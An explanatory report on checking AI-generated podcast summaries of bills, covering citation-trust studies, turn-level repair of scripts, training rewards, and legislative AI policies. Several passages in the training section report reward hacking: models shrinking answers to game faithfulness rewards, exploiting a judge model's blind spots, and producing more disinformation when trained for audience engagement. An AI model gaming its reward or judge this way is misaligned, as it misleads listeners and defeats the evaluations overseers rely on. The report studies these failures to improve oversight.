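Google's NotebookLM player gained 10-second rewind and skip buttons in April 2026, according to jetstream.blog's *NotebookLM Audio Overview Player UI Update* (2026). Ten seconds of speech is about 25 words, which is enough to replay a word such as "encouraged" but not to find something the hosts discussed five minutes earlier.

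The player can also double the speed, which would turn 150 words a minute into 300. Nowrin and Vertanen describe an earlier experiment in which people caught fewer dictation errors at 300 words a minute than at 200 or 100, so normal speed is probably better for anyone listening for errors.

### Asking questions by voice

A listener can ask about something the script never mentions, such as whether patients can sue. Google's AI hosts can answer such a question partway through the recording.

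In the exchanges that Biswas and Lin studied, 29% of users' responses asked the chatbot to support its answer or disputed it. This figure overstates how often people check, because it leaves out everyone who read an answer and stopped there. Asking "Are you sure?" only gets another answer from the system that made the claim. "Read me the sentence that creates the compensation fund" is better, because an aide can search the bill for whatever sentence the system provides.

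Google does not store these voice exchanges, and the user can share only the original recording. If the hosts correct an error for one legislator, a colleague who plays the recording will still hear the error. The legislator should write down any important answer, or ask the question again in the notebook's written chat, which provides citations.

### Trust in citations that nobody opens

A transcript linked to the bill is the most complete aid, because a listener can check every statement against the bill and search for a word like "lawsuit". But experiments with written answers suggest that most people won't open the links.

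In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. They checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12%.

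Making sources more visible gets people to look at them, but not to open them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people used a chatbot to research an essay on a disputed topic, such as universal health care. When the sources' details were always visible, participants moved the mouse over them about 24 to 27 times each, compared with 4 or 5 times when the details were hidden. Some of these movements may have been accidental. With every design, participants opened fewer than one source each on average.

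Citations could therefore make listeners trust a bad summary more. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. In He and Liu's experiment, a sidebar of sources also made participants agree more with the claims about the topic. Even attentive people may miss a bad source. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports that participants spent more time on an answer with references, but found no evidence that they noticed invalid links.

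This is a good reason not to treat a citation as proof that someone has checked the summary, but a weaker reason to leave citations out. Listeners already find spoken answers with no source as credible as those with a reputable one, so section numbers may not add much trust. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people also trusted random citations less than relevant ones, so they paid at least some attention to the citations.

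Even if the legislator never opens the links, they save time for an aide whose job is to check the summary. If the transcript also displayed the provision beside each statement, the aide could compare "encouraged" with "shall" without opening a link.

### Keeping the audio worth listening to

Too many quotations and section numbers would make a podcast tedious, and a legislator may stop listening. For example, reading a sentence of the bill after each of 60 statements would add 10 minutes to a 12-minute recording.

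Quoting only the most important provisions makes more sense. For the clinic bill, quoting four of them would take about 40 seconds. Adding section numbers for the seven provisions that the script mentions would take 8 seconds, and reading the list of omissions would take 11. The total is about a minute, or 8% of a 12-minute recording.

Products could also offer a checkable version alongside a livelier one. Microsoft already lets users switch between a single narrator and two hosts for the same document.

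The effect on attention is harder to calculate than the added time, but an office could test it by planting the same three errors in a plain recording and a checkable one, playing each to different staff members, and counting how many errors each group catches. It should also ask the listeners whether they would choose to listen to the version they heard again.

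## Correcting the script and training the model that writes it

A developer can fix many errors in a spoken summary while it is still a script. The simplest approach is to rewrite faulty turns while the model is still writing. Training the model to make fewer errors takes more work, and it can backfire if the training rewards the wrong thing.

### Repairing the script turn by turn

Dutta and colleagues, who graded podcast scripts turn by turn for faithfulness, also built *catch-n-repair*, a method for improving them. Its first three steps happen once, and the last two happen every time a model writes a script.

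1. **Write bad examples.** Llama 3.1 70B writes podcast scripts with instructions to add general knowledge, loose associations and plausible details that aren't in the document.
2. **Label them.** The same model grades each turn from 1 to 5. A turn with a 4 or 5 counts as faithful, and the rest count as unfaithful. This produced 17,561 faithful turns and 9,436 unfaithful ones.
3. **Train a detector.** A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, learns from these examples to label a turn as faithful or unfaithful.
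4. **Catch.** As another model writes a new script, the detector checks each turn.
5. **Repair.** If the detector flags a turn, the writing model sees the faulty version as an example of what to avoid and rewrites it using only facts stated in the document. It then goes on to the next turn.

Repairing each turn immediately is better than waiting for the full script, because later turns can build on an error. If one host invents a compensation fund for the clinic bill, the other will probably ask how patients can apply to it. However, the rewritten turn goes into the script without a second check, so a bad repair can get through. Running the detector again on each rewrite would be an easy improvement.

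Dutta and colleagues tested the detector on 3,039 turns and measured its F1 score. For unfaithful turns, this combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of unfaithful turns that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The detector's F1 score was 79.9% for faithful turns and 67.3% for unfaithful ones. These scores can be used to estimate how many turns of each kind the detector passed and flagged.

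| Turns | Passed | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,973 faithful | 1,504 | 469 |
| 1,066 unfaithful | 287 | 779 |

The detector therefore caught about 73% of the unfaithful turns and wrongly flagged about 24% of the faithful ones. In a script with 27 faithful turns and 3 unfaithful ones, it would catch about two of the three and flag six or seven faithful turns. False alarms matter less here than they would to an aide because the software does the rewriting, but each unnecessary rewrite could remove a correct detail.

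Long bills are a bigger problem because the detector reads at most 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 55 printed pages, and the software cuts off the rest. The detector could therefore flag a correct statement about a late section of a 300-page bill.

### What happened to coverage

Dutta and colleagues tested the full method on 40 documents held out of training. Half came from the same five fields as the training documents, and half were unfamiliar types, such as exam evaluations. The table shows some of the average scores GPT-4o gave before and after repair, on a scale of 1 to 5.

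| Model and documents | Faithfulness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, familiar | 4.2 → 4.4 | 4.9 → 4.8 |
| GPT-4o, unfamiliar | 4.0 → 4.4 | 4.7 → 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, familiar | 4.1 → 4.2 | 3.8 → 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, unfamiliar | 3.7 → 4.1 | 3.4 → 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, familiar | 4.2 → 4.3 | 2.8 → 3.1 |

Faithfulness rose for every model tested. Coverage usually fell slightly, perhaps because a rewrite limited to explicit facts contains less, but Llama's coverage rose. Each group had only 20 documents, and the familiar group included four policy and four legal documents, so the smallest changes could be due to chance.

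It is also hard to tell how much these gains would help a legislator. In a 30-turn script, raising the average by 0.2 takes six points in total. The repair could have gained them by removing an invented fund (from 1 to 5) and improving one mixed turn (from 3 to 5), or by cutting harmless background from six turns (from 4 to 5 each) and leaving the fund in place.

Catch-n-repair can't restore a provision that the script never mentions, because the detector only checks turns that exist. A developer could add a step that compares the finished script with the provision checklist, has the model write a turn for each important provision that is missing, and runs the detector on the new turns. The script would be longer, but it would include the ban on private lawsuits.

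### Supplying the law that a bill amends

Repair can also make a correct script worse if the software has only the bill. A detector without the existing record-keeping law could flag the clinic script's correct statement about keeping records for 90 days instead of 30, and the rewrite might drop it.

The text of an amendment can leave out far more than one number. Tom Graves, then a Republican representative from Georgia, told Roll Call (2019) that one line saying "strike this" could remove 100 pages of current law without the reader knowing what those pages said.

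The House's Comparative Print Suite finds the existing law and makes the changes automatically. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz (2023), in *Executing United States Bills into Law*, describe how it works. The software looks for phrases such as "is amended", translates each amendment into a formal command, retrieves the law as it stood on the bill's date, and carries out the command. In their notation, the amendment to section 12(b) in the housing bill would look roughly like this:

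select law("Housing Code"):section("12(b)"); strike search("ten days"); insert "thirty days";

If "ten days" appears twice in section 12(b), the software issues a warning or an error, unless the bill's instruction is to replace the words "each place" they appear. A language model might pick one of the two without flagging the ambiguity.

Mador-Haim and Hershowitz ran the software on 194,151 amendments from the 117th Congress (2021–2022). It could interpret 94.5% of them but completed only 69%. In about 12% of cases it couldn't find the cited law, mostly because the database was incomplete. In another 11% the law's text didn't match the amendment, sometimes because of a typo in the bill. The software reports its failures, so an aide knows which amendments to look up by hand.

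Those figures are from 2023 or earlier, and the House has since refined the software. According to the Office of the Clerk (2026), which runs it, all House staff can compare versions of a bill, but only the Advanced Edition shows how a bill changes current law. More than 400 House staff have that edition, which requires an online course, and more than 70 Senate staff have it through a pilot. An aide with access could upload the comparison to the podcast tool along with the bill. The comparison should label the old and new text in words, not just with strikethrough and underlining.

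Offices without such a tool could use *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection of laws and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. The software has to find the right version as well as the right law. *VersionRAG* (2025) cites Britain's Localism Act 2011, where the 2012 and 2022 versions of one part differ in only four of 351 lines. Software that looks for similar text could easily retrieve the wrong version, so it should filter by date first.

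Supplying more documents doesn't guarantee a more faithful summary. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had three models summarize 200 clinical trials for different audiences, with and without abstracts of related research. Adding the abstracts raised the share of sentences supported by the trial record only 1.3 percentage points. The comparison with legislation is loose, because the abstracts were optional background, while an amendment may be impossible to understand without the law it changes. But a model given both texts can still confuse current law with the proposed changes.

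### Rewarding accuracy alone

Correcting a script doesn't change the model that wrote it, so the model keeps making the same errors. Additional training can change the model, and at least one government has trained a model on legislation. *LLaMandement* (2024) describes how France's public finance directorate adapted Meta's LLaMA to summarize amendments. There are tens of thousands of these a year, averaging about two pages. The directorate used AI summaries during work on the 2024 finance bill. Training can also improve basic legal skills. In tests by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, it raised a model's score for returning the text at a given citation in the US Code from 52% to 100%.

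One common method is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to the same request, and software gives each a score called a reward. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, so the result depends on what the reward measures.

If the reward measures only faithfulness, the safest script about the clinic bill is the single sentence "The act takes effect on January 1, 2028." It scores 100% because the bill supports everything in it. A script that correctly conveys all 12 provisions but makes one mistake scores 92%. Training would favor the one-sentence script, even though a legislator would learn almost nothing from it.

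Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem at Meta while training Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions (*Learning to Reason for Factuality*). They found that a model can learn to give shorter, less detailed answers because one correct fact is much easier to produce than 50. When they trained the model on the most accurate of ten sample answers to each question, the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

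They then used reinforcement learning with several different rewards. The table shows the averages over six sets of questions. The last column gives how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no change in overall quality.

| What the reward measured | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred by judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
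| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

In this experiment, rewarding accuracy alone made the model's answers less relevant, although the model did not say less than the original. Adding a reward for detail reduced relevance further. When asked about Leon Wildes in an early test, the model said he was an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law in general. Only a reward for relevance, based on whether a judge preferred the new answer to the original model's, brought quality back up.

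A script about a bill could go wrong in a similar way. General facts about data breaches would count as unsupported, so the model would have to pad the script with material from the bill, such as its title, list of definitions and section headings. This material would be faithful to the bill but would do little to help anyone decide how to vote.

### A reward for summaries of bills

Coverage could take the place of both detail and relevance, because the provision checklist specifies which facts matter. A simple reward would add the two measures and subtract a penalty for grave errors:

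reward = faithfulness + weighted coverage − 0.5 × number of grave errors

Here a grave error is an invention or a false statement about one of the four most important provisions. The table applies this to four possible scripts about the clinic bill, using the same weights as before.

| Script | Faithfulness | Coverage | Sum | After penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the audit power and the start date | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
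| The original script | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.80 |
| All 12 provisions and an invented fund | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.42 |
| Eight provisions, including the four most important | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Faithfulness alone doesn't distinguish the first script from the last. The sum does, but it ranks the script with the invented fund highest. Adding the penalty ranks the last script first, which seems right for a legislator who won't read the bill. Someone could reasonably disagree, because the script with the invented fund conveys four more provisions, and it would rank first if the penalty were below about 0.12.

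No one seems to have trained a model with this reward, but related projects use most of its parts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts before training starts, then adds rewards for general quality and correct format, and a penalty for length. A length penalty would matter for a 300-page bill, because without one the model could best raise coverage by reading out the whole bill.

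*SUMONE* (2026), which trains models to summarize an AI agent's past work, measures coverage without a checklist. It hides parts of the original, has a model reconstruct them with the help of the summary, and bases the summary's reward on how complete and accurate the reconstruction is. For the clinic bill, a model would try to reconstruct section 5 from the script and should fail, because the script never mentions lawsuits. The method might work less well for standard provisions, which a model could guess from other bills.

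Training would probably take hundreds or thousands of bills, each with its own checklist, so models would have to draft most of the checklists. If those checklists regularly omitted expiry dates, the model being trained would get no reward for mentioning them and could learn to leave them out.

### Learning from pairs of summaries

Another method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. *TrueBrief* (2026) uses it to train small models to prefer summaries without made-up content.

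Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, train models on pairs of summaries with almost identical wording, so that the models learn from the factual difference and not from style. Two automatic measures score both summaries, one by comparing meanings and the other by checking whether the source implies the summary. A pair goes into the training data only if both measures score the same summary higher. This method made all four models they tried more factually consistent on one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts.

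Near-identical pairs seem ideal for teaching a model not to change the force of a provision. The better summary could be "Clinics must report data breaches within 72 hours", and the worse one could replace "must" with "should". But a measure of similar meaning might score the two almost equally and prefer the wrong one, in which case the filter would discard these pairs. A developer could avoid this by taking correct sentences and deliberately changing the binding word, because they would then already know which version is right.

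Ye and colleagues also show that changing how a model chooses words can affect factual consistency, even without training. Many chatbots use *random sampling*, which picks each word at random, weighted by its probability. *Beam search* compares several candidate word sequences and keeps the most probable. On news articles, Llama 3.2 3B scored 86.1 out of 100 for factual consistency with beam search and 67.3 with random sampling. Where the software allows it, a developer could use beam search for statements about the bill and random sampling for the banter.

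Preference training has drawbacks too. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried DPO on the same model and reached 67.8% accuracy, almost the same as the 68.1% from their best reinforcement learning. But the judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's only 38% of the time. The researchers had chosen the training pairs for accuracy, with no reward for relevance.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and chooses among the sentences it writes. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) has a model write candidate sentences, then selects a set that fits a length limit, using a factuality score for each sentence. For a bill, the software could write several sentences about each provision, then keep the best-supported sentence for each of the most important provisions. Someone would still have to check the words that join the sentences.

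### Rewarding what listeners like

A company that sells podcasts has a reason to train for enjoyment, and the existing tests of podcast scripts mostly measure that. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PodBench*, gave models 800 podcast-writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each script on how well it followed instructions and, separately, on its quality out of 100:

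- 45 points for substance, which includes insight, argument, multiple perspectives and emotional resonance;
- 30 points for narrative, including an opening hook; and
- 25 points for how natural the script sounds.

The grading instructions include factual accuracy only as part of an item on information density, with no separate score for whether the source supports the script. They rank a pure "what it is" listing as the weakest kind of content, so a plain account of what a bill does would get a low mark for insight.

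The instructions for writing the scripts are stricter and prohibit outside knowledge, but they also ban source citations like "according to the article". Hosts who followed this rule would probably never say "under section one". A user could ask for section numbers, since the instructions give the user's requests priority.

Xu and colleagues present PodBench as a research tool and don't suggest training on it, but its grades would make a tempting reward because they predict people's preferences well. On 200 test requests, they agreed with the majority of human judges 87% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 83% of the time. Developers would also see plenty of room to improve, since GPT-5.1, the best model tested, scored 95.5 for following instructions but only 69.6 for quality.

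Rewarding a model for audience approval can make it less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more. Disinformation rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

These are relative increases, so 188.6% more could mean a rise from 1% of posts to about 3%. The audiences were also simulated, and a podcast about a bill isn't meant to win votes. But a company that trained its hosts on how many listeners finish an episode would be using a similar reward. An invented compensation fund makes a better story than a ban on lawsuits, and most listeners would never find out that the fund wasn't in the bill.

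### When the writer and the judge share a blind spot

All of these methods depend on an automatic judge, and a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to summarize speech from a larger "teacher" model and sometimes produced repeated phrases or made-up content that the teacher still scored highly. The researchers reduced the problem by adding a final round of training in which a different model, GPT-4.1, chose between pairs of summaries.

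A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each miss 15% of invented statements and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 2% (0.15 × 0.15) will get past both. If they miss the same statements, the figure stays at 15%. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so the real figure is probably somewhere in between.

Dutta and colleagues guarded against this in two ways. They trained their detector on Llama's labels but used GPT-4o to grade the repaired scripts. They then repeated the grading with Qwen2.5-72B and again found improvements for every model. Under Qwen's grading, GPT-4o's scripts rose from 4.1 to 4.5 on familiar documents and from 3.9 to 4.4 on unfamiliar ones, slightly larger gains than under GPT-4o's grading. This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't just a quirk of one judge. It doesn't rule out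 errors that all three models would miss, such as a statement of current law that was true until last year. The student graders could have helped catch such errors, but they only graded scripts without repairs.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also used different models for training and final evaluation. They had no human check either, because of the cost. They cite an estimate of $4 to verify one long answer by hand. A 12-minute script about a bill would cost far more to check, since an aide could need two hours to go through all of its statements.

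A developer doesn't need people to check every script, though. The developer could keep a few dozen carefully checked bills out of the training and score each new version of the model on them. If the automatic judge's scores keep rising while the human scores stay flat, the model is probably learning the judge's weaknesses, and more training with that judge won't help.

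## A checking routine for a busy office

An office can't retrain the model behind its podcast tool, so it has to check the output, but few offices have time to check everything. Committee staffs in Congress are about 40% smaller than in 1980, according to written testimony by Noveck (2025). How much checking a recording needs depends on what the legislator or minister will do after hearing it.

### Matching the check to the stakes

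The times in the table are estimates for a bill with 12 provisions and a recording with 40 statements about it. They are based on assumed times of three minutes to add each provision to the checklist, one minute to look for it in the script, and two minutes to check each statement.

| Use | What to check | Who does it | Estimated time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General orientation | The bill's version, and its section headings against the script | Whoever makes the recording | 10 minutes |
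| Preparing for a meeting | Every provision, and the 10 riskiest statements | The aide who covers the subject | 70 minutes |
| Deciding a vote or amendment | Every provision, every statement, and the laws the bill amends | The same aide and a second person | 3 hours |

Orientation means finding out whether a bill deserves more attention. A mistake at this point usually does little harm, because someone will read the bill before the legislator acts on it. Comparing the bill's headings with the script takes a few minutes and can reveal that the hosts skipped a whole section, such as one on lawsuits. The legislator should also know that nobody has checked the individual statements.

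Errors matter more before a meeting because the legislator may repeat what the hosts said. Telling clinic owners that the clinic bill only "encourages" them to report data breaches would be embarrassing, and an owner who believed it could be fined.

Before a vote, the second person should reread the most important provisions without looking at the first person's verdicts. A minister's staff can ask the officials who worked on the bill to do this. The legislator should read those provisions too, since the clinic bill has only four.

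At three minutes per provision, a checklist of 300 provisions would take 15 hours. For a bill that long, the aide can check only the sections that matter for the decision and tell the legislator which sections nobody checked.

A legislator might also play an unchecked recording on Monday out of curiosity and then rely on it for a vote on Thursday. Stating the level of checking in the file name, for example "unchecked, orientation only", makes this less likely.

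### Why the checklist comes first

The aide should write the provision checklist before anyone plays the recording, so the hosts' choice of topics doesn't shape the list. If the recording already exists, a colleague who hasn't heard it can write the list.

The order also matters for the legislator. A correction is much more useful before the drive than after it, because someone who has believed for two days that the clinic bill creates a compensation fund may have already told a reporter.

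An early checklist can also improve the recording, because the aide can use it to instruct the software to "cover sections 1, 2, 5 and 6, and state what each one requires". The software may still skip a section or get it wrong, so the instruction doesn't replace the check.

### Why random spot checks are weak

A tempting shortcut is to pick a few statements at random and approve the recording if they are all correct. Suppose 2 of the 40 statements are wrong and the aide checks 10. The first wrong statement has a 30 in 40 chance of being outside the sample. If it is, the second has a 29 in 39 chance of being outside too:

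chance of missing both = 30/40 × 29/39 ≈ 56%

chance of finding at least one = 100% − 56% = 44%

The aide would therefore approve the faulty recording more often than not. The table shows how slowly the odds improve with more checking.

| Statements checked | Estimated time | Finds at least one error | Finds both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 minutes | 24% | 1% |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 44% | 6% |
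| 20 | 40 minutes | 76% | 24% |
| 27 | 54 minutes | 90% | 45% |
| 40 | 80 minutes | 100% | 100% |

The same 20 minutes would be better spent on statements about duties, exceptions, penalties, dates, and laws that the bill changes or overrides. If 10 of the 40 statements are of these kinds, and each error has a 60% chance of being among them, checking those 10 would find at least one error 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). The 60% is only an assumption, but there is some reason to expect more errors in these statements, because they depend on exact words and numbers. Even if errors were spread evenly, the aide would be as likely to find one as with a random sample, and it would be more likely to matter.

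In the clinic script, this order catches "encouraged" and "every clinic". It misses the invented compensation fund and the claim that the bill spends $12 million, so the aide should also check statements about money and about anything people would gain from the bill. The aide still needs the checklist to find that the script omits the ban on lawsuits.

An office that makes dozens of recordings can use random checks to estimate how often its tool makes mistakes. The checks can also deter staff from breaking the rules, because people who expect an inspection may be more careful.

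### What Congress allows

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan uses random checks as a deterrent. Her office holds unannounced "spot checks" of how staff use AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Staff must take AI training, and can use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate final products such as speeches. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*, Slotkin said employees are "personally responsible for whatever information you put in front of the senator". Under that rule, an aide who sends the senator an unchecked audio summary would be responsible for its mistakes.

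Most offices have to work out their own approach. The House and Senate both allow Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude. Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation told Tews (2026), in *Can Congress Use AI?*, that there is little official training and that people are confused about which uses are appropriate. Some members have banned AI in their offices.

These approvals may not cover podcast tools. The Senate memo published in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* lists summarizing and preparing briefing material among the uses of Copilot Chat, but does not mention audio. It approves "Google Workspace with Gemini Chat" without naming Google's notebook product. McDaniel (2026) reported in September, in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, that Senate offices also can't use more advanced AI tools. An aide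 should ask the chamber's technology office before uploading anything.

The House adopted its AI policy in September 2024. According to The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, which relied on a POPVOX Foundation review, staff may generally use AI for internal work that isn't sensitive and won't feed into major decisions. A manager must approve more sophisticated uses, such as drafting talking points. An audio summary used for orientation seems to fit the general rule, and one that supplies talking points for a meeting probably needs approval. Using a summary to decide a vote would be hard to reconcile with the policy.

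House guidance also bars staff from using AI to finalize legislation, make personnel decisions or create deepfakes. Staff who break the rules can lose their jobs or their access to AI tools, and can face fines or prison. But nobody interviewed for the Inquirer's story knew of anyone the House or Senate had disciplined, and most of the staff interviewed didn't know the rules. Detection depends largely on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves.

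House rules on AI cover little. Representative Luna's public summary of an amendment to the annual defense bill contained chatbot text, which didn't break the rules because the ban applies to finalizing legislation. Luna responded that most staff use AI and that using it for a summary was not illegal.

The stray chatbot text was harmless, but the same line described something as "Identical to H.R. 100 (118th Congress)". If that referred to the amendment, a checker could have tested the claim by comparing the amendment with H.R. 100. Reading the summary once before filing it would have caught the chatbot text, but not a mistake in that claim.

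POPVOX Foundation's template for congressional offices, *Generative AI Use Policy*, is stricter. It prohibits using AI to replace human judgment on votes and requires staff to "always fact-check outputs", but includes no method for doing so. It also bars them from entering draft legislation that isn't public yet, so an aide who wants a podcast about an unpublished amendment would need an exception or another way to explain it.

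### Rules in other parliaments

Other parliaments tend to agree that a person has to check AI output, but give few details about how:

- **France.** The National Assembly's charter requires systematic human verification of AI-assisted work before use, and staff have to tell members when they have used AI, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026). Cloud-based tools may process only public information.
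- **Italy.** Draft guidelines for members of the Chamber of Deputies require users to verify summarized content before using it. Responsibility stays with whoever ordered the use of AI, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content* reported. The Chamber planned to adopt them in September 2026.
- **Britain.** All staff groups have received guidance on AI, and the House of Lords is testing AI summaries of the evidence that committees receive, according to Davies (2026), in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*.
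- **Australia.** The Parliament of Australia's *AI transparency statement* limits current use to internal administrative tasks, with "comprehensive human review" of all outputs.

France's disclosure rule would be especially useful for audio, because a legislator who knows that an aide's briefing came from an AI podcast can ask whether anyone compared it with the bill.

In its *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024), the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organization of national parliaments, recommends starting with small pilot projects and keeping strong human oversight. A related IPU page, *Ethical principles*, calls for more frequent human checks of generative AI and advises against interactions that simulate social relationships. The advice on simulated relationships doesn't mention podcasts, but it might apply to friendly AI hosts that answer a legislator's questions by voice.

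Finland's parliament has proposed software that would turn documents of 10 to 1,000 pages into summaries and podcasts that people can play while walking or driving. The proposal, in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Summarizing of parliamentary documents and conversion into podcasts* (2024), describes how the system should work but does not report results.

The Finnish plan sets a maximum error rate of 1% in a random sample of summaries and 2% in a random sample of audio files, but doesn't define "error rate". If the limit applies to statements, about 45% of recordings with 60 statements would contain an error even at the stricter 1% rate. If it means that only one recording in 100 may contain an error, each statement would have to be right about 99.98% of the time.

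A small random sample couldn't confirm the second, stricter meaning. If 2% of summaries contained an error, twice the limit, a sample of 50 would still have a 36% chance of including no summaries with errors (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The plan also sets no target for omissions and has no step in which a person checks each recording. The software appears to make the audio from the original document, not the written summary, so an aide who checked only the summary could miss errors in the recording.

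### What to keep on record

An office should be able to reconstruct how it made a recording. A record for the clinic podcast could look like this:

- Bill: version approved by committee, May 4, 2027
- Files uploaded: the bill and the existing record-keeping law
- Tool and date: Gemini Notebook, May 5, 2027
- Format and prompt: Deep Dive, "focus on what clinics have to do"
- Script: transcript, saved with the audio file
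- Check: meeting level, with the checklist, the verdicts and the names of the people who did it

Saving the prompt, the source files and the script would take perhaps five minutes, and it can help explain mistakes later. The prompt in this example was about clinics' duties, which may be why the hosts never mentioned that patients can't sue. The files show whether the model had the law it needed. The script is the most important to keep, because the same prompt could produce a different conversation the next day.

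Legislatures don't necessarily keep such records. Staff in Britain's House of Commons who help members draft bills and amendments can use Copilot Chat, but the House keeps no record of whether or when they do, according to *Legislative Drafting* (Smith, 2026). In the United States, two leading House Democrats want President Trump's chatbot conversations preserved, and the law may require it, according to *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (Dille, 2026). Rules on presidential records don't apply to a legislator's office, but the office has its own reason to keep the script, because without it nobody can tell whether a mistake came from the recording or from the listener's memory.

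### When the bill changes

An amendment can make an accurate recording wrong. For example, if the clinic bill exempts clinics with fewer than 10 staff and a committee raises that limit to 50, a podcast that gives the old limit would mislead listeners.

This could happen often. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for members, prepared 21,484 amendments in the 2023–2024 Congress. That is about two for every bill introduced. But many bills attract none, while members filed hundreds to this year's defense bill.

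When a new version of the bill appears, the aide can compare it with the version on record and update the checklist. A changed definition needs extra care because it can alter duties whose wording stays the same. If an amendment replaces the whole bill, the aide should withdraw the recording and start again.

For a small change to the bill, adding a spoken correction to the beginning of the existing podcast is safer than generating a new one. "The committee has since exempted clinics with fewer than 50 staff" takes about four seconds to say. A new script could introduce errors into parts that were right before, so the aide would have to check all of it again.

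The recording should also begin with the bill's version and date, so a legislator who finds it on their phone a month later has some warning that it may be out of date.

### Recordings from lobbyists

Illinois Capitol Group's podcast on state AI laws shows that lobbying firms have begun making this kind of audio. Nobody seems to have counted how many firms send recordings to legislators. According to the newsletter Keeping Pace, lobbyists and advocacy groups already use AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, in their dealings with Congress. Adding a podcast would cost them very little.

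The hidden prompt behind someone else's recording can slant it without making any statement in it false. A clinic association that opposes the clinic bill could ask the software to "focus on what this will cost clinics". The hosts might then describe the deadline, the fines and the audits, but not the exemption for small clinics. A group that supports the bill could ask "how this protects patients" and get a recording that leaves out the ban on lawsuits.

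The office can ask the sender for the bill version, the uploaded files, the prompt and the script. Honest answers would save time, but the sender could leave out an instruction. The aide therefore still has to compare the recording with a checklist made from the bill. The legislator should know if most of the provisions missing from the recording would hurt the sender's case.

When a lobby group makes a recording, its two cheerful hosts can sound like independent commentators, and there is no letterhead to identify the source as there would be on a leaflet. Whoever passes the recording on should say who made it. If nobody has checked it, the legislator should treat it as that group's argument, however neutral the voices sound.

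### Whether checking is worth the time

Checking may use up the time the recording saves. Congress has had this problem with AI-drafted bills. One person who has advised the House Office of Legislative Counsel told Politico that its lawyers spend longer fixing such drafts than they would spend writing the bills themselves, Stan reported. The mistakes include wrong terms and incorrect citations, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*.

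That estimate comes from one anonymous person and concerns drafting, which has to be more exact than a summary. AI can save time when the results are easy to verify. Sydney Broome, press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields of Louisiana, told The Washington Post that it saves her three or four hours a week. She uses Claude for tasks such as finding reporters' contact details. A phone call quickly shows whether a number is right, but a claim that a bill creates no exemptions takes much longer to check.

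Whether a spoken summary is worth the time depends on its use. Ten minutes is well spent on a first look at a bill that the legislator would otherwise ignore. Before a meeting, the check takes about 70 minutes, but 36 of those go to the reusable checklist, so the extra time is about half an hour.

Before a vote, the objection is mostly right. A bill with 12 provisions might fill five pages, which an aide could read carefully in 15 minutes and turn into a one-page memo within an hour. Fully checking the podcast would take an estimated three times as long, and the memo would probably be more reliable. A legislator who prefers to listen can use ordinary text-to-speech software to hear the memo in about three minutes.

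A full check makes more sense when many people have already heard the recording. If half of a committee has played a podcast that describes a compensation fund that isn't in the bill, those members need a correction that names the error, because a separate memo about the bill might never mention the fund.
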